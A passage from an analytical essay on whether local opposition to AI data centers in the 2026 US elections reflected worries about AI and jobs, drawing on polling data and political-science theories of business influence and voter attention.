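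Data centers therefore probably changed some votes, but no one has shown how many. "AI mattered" and "AI barely drove votes" can both be true, because Reason counts everyone for whom data centers were a substantial factor, while Buchanan counts only those who said AI drove their vote. A better test would compare how votes shifted between 2024 and 2026 in similar districts with and without a proposed data center.

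### Is opposition to data centers really about jobs?

People might vote against a data center because it is the only part of AI they can vote against. A paralegal who expects AI to take over her work has no ballot measure on job loss to vote on, but she can help block a data center. If many people think this way, the local results partly reflected concern about jobs.

Most opponents give other reasons. When Gallup asked them in April to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, and Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* reports that 22% cited quality of life. About one in five mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining concerns were about AI itself. In the Massachusetts survey in August, 28% of respondents mentioned the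 environment and 15% mentioned quality of life.

Electricity bills similarly come first when polls offer a list of reasons. In March, 72% of opponents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that electricity costs were part of the reason, while 64% chose water use and 41% chose noise. The list had no other reasons, so nobody could choose job loss. TrueDot.ai's list did include harm from AI. Higher electricity bills came first with 23%, and AI harms tied with strain on the power grid at 15%. Even if everyone who chose AI harms was thinking about jobs, that would be only about one person in seven.

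People mention jobs mostly as a reason to support data centers. In Gallup's survey, 55% of supporters mentioned job opportunities. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that "jobs" was among the words supporters used most, while opponents wrote most often about water, resources and the environment. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 27.1% of respondents said more local jobs would be on their mind, and 58.8% said higher energy or water prices would be.

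Opposition to data centers rises as they get closer to home, which is perhaps the best evidence that it is mostly local. Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers in the country, in the state and in their own town, and Lundry reports that opposition rose from 40% to 52% to 65%. A data center in Ohio can run the software that replaces a worker in New Jersey, so anyone who objects because of job loss should oppose data centers in both states. At least 25 of the 65 points must therefore come from people who object to the location. The other 40 could include some worry about jobs, the climate or the national power grid.

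The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 survey that compared data centers with a petrochemical facility, a car factory and a large warehouse. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that Americans judge data centers much as they judge "other big industrial projects nearby". Opposition has grown a great deal since then, and some of the newer opponents may have different motives.

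Growing dislike of AI is unlikely to explain that growth, since in the Annenberg surveys opposition to data centers rose by 12 points while views of AI held steady. Heavy AI users were also much less negative than nonusers about AI's effect on the country, but almost as opposed to local data centers (60% versus 64%). Worry about jobs could still be a cause, however. Annenberg reports that heavy users' optimism disappears when the subject is jobs, and among all adults, the share expecting AI to harm employment was 46 points higher than the share expecting it to help.

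Some evidence does link data centers to wider worries about AI. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a local data center with no AI-specific rules, and 57% opposed it. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that opposition fell to 38% when the proposal included safety guardrails. But people may have liked the second proposal because it offered them more, not because they were worried about AI. The result would be more persuasive if the institute had also tested a promise of lower electricity bills and found a smaller effect.

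Speakers at the Newsweek webinar had heard these wider worries firsthand. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control. He also said young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just starting. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". The complaint that nobody works there could be about automation, or just about how few local people a data center employs.

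Some opponents are probably worried about jobs, but bills, water and land explain most of the opposition. The 40 victories are therefore poor evidence of how people would vote on AI and employment. Data centers are also more visible than job loss, and a town can stop one immediately and at little expense, while no similar vote would save an accountant's job.

### How a low rank can help the AI industry

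In the 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that organized business does best on issues voters ignore. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. These rules matter a great deal to managers but interest few other people. Politicians can't win votes by mastering such a subject, so they rely on people who already know it, most of whom work for the companies concerned. Reporters depend on the same experts. Officials and business representatives then settle the details in committees the public never hears about.

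When an issue has the public's attention, politicians can gain votes by taking on business, and a lobbyist's expertise counts for less when thousands of angry people are calling. Culpepper's contrasting case was executive pay, which became a public scandal and was much harder for managers to control.

If he is right, AI companies should have more influence over rules on AI and employment than over rules on data centers. Most senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to be one of voters' main issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Staff with that view have little reason to spend a month on a bill about automated layoffs, and may gladly accept a company's draft instead.

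Public support for rules doesn't remove this advantage. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September, 91% considered guardrails for AI important, including 74% who considered them very important. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, and 9% opposed them. About three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

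In an AP-NORC poll published in October, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting the workforce (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But few thought either party was better at handling AI, so voters who want action have little guidance on whom to vote for. None of these questions covered what people would give up for the rules they wanted.

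A company facing public opinion like this can support regulation in principle while working to weaken the details. At the Newsweek webinar, Nick Penniman accused some AI leaders of doing this. Penniman is hardly neutral, since he founded Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but Culpepper's theory would predict this tactic.

### What AI money achieved in 2026

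The industry also spent heavily in public. Leading the Future, a political network with backing from prominent Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. Its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. Chow reports that super PACs favoring rapid AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. (A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.)

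Culpepper's argument helps explain why the money may have achieved so little. Elections draw more public attention than any other part of politics, and data centers had become one of the more prominent issues in them. A company that wants a favorable definition in a technical rule might do better to hire ten lobbyists than to buy $10 million of television ads.

The spending may have worked even where the candidates it supported lost. Members of Congress who watched a super PAC attack a colleague may decide to avoid the subject, and that influence would not appear in election results. A network that supports both parties also has allies in Congress whichever party wins. And because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans everywhere, some of the candidates with AI backing may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

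### Opinion can constrain politicians without ranking high

Politicians also worry about what voters *could* come to care about. In his 1990 book *The Logic of Congressional Action*, the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress consider how inattentive voters would react if a challenger told them how the member had voted. An issue that only 1% of people name as a priority can still be dangerous to a politician if 86% are on one side of it and the other party can use it in an advertisement.

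Several events of the past two years fit this account. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI, although hardly any voters called AI their top issue. Abbott said in 2025 that Texas would be the global center for Google's AI data centers, then paused their construction before the 2026 election, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Mamo interpreted Abbott's and Shapiro's shifts as signs of growing public resistance, but admitted he had not seen their private polls.

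Cygnal's poll also suggests that politicians who look only at the 1% could underestimate support for regulating AI. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters who didn't choose a candidate because of AI may still approve when that candidate regulates it, and a politician can act on such an issue with little political risk because few supporters will object.

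This kind of pressure probably protects people less well from job losses than from data centers. Arnold thought voters could hold a legislator responsible only if they noticed an effect, could connect it to a government action, and could see what the legislator had contributed. In Wilmington, residents knew where the site was, the council had approved the rezoning, and the names of the members who voted for it were public. When a company stops hiring graduates, there may be no government action for voters to connect it to.

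Eight in ten adults want the government to protect workers, but a member of Congress who does nothing about AI and jobs has cast no vote that a challenger could attack. Supporters of regulation could try to force a vote, for example on a bill about layoffs caused by AI. Mamo mentioned such rules as a possibility but acknowledged that they would be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to tell when automation caused a job loss.
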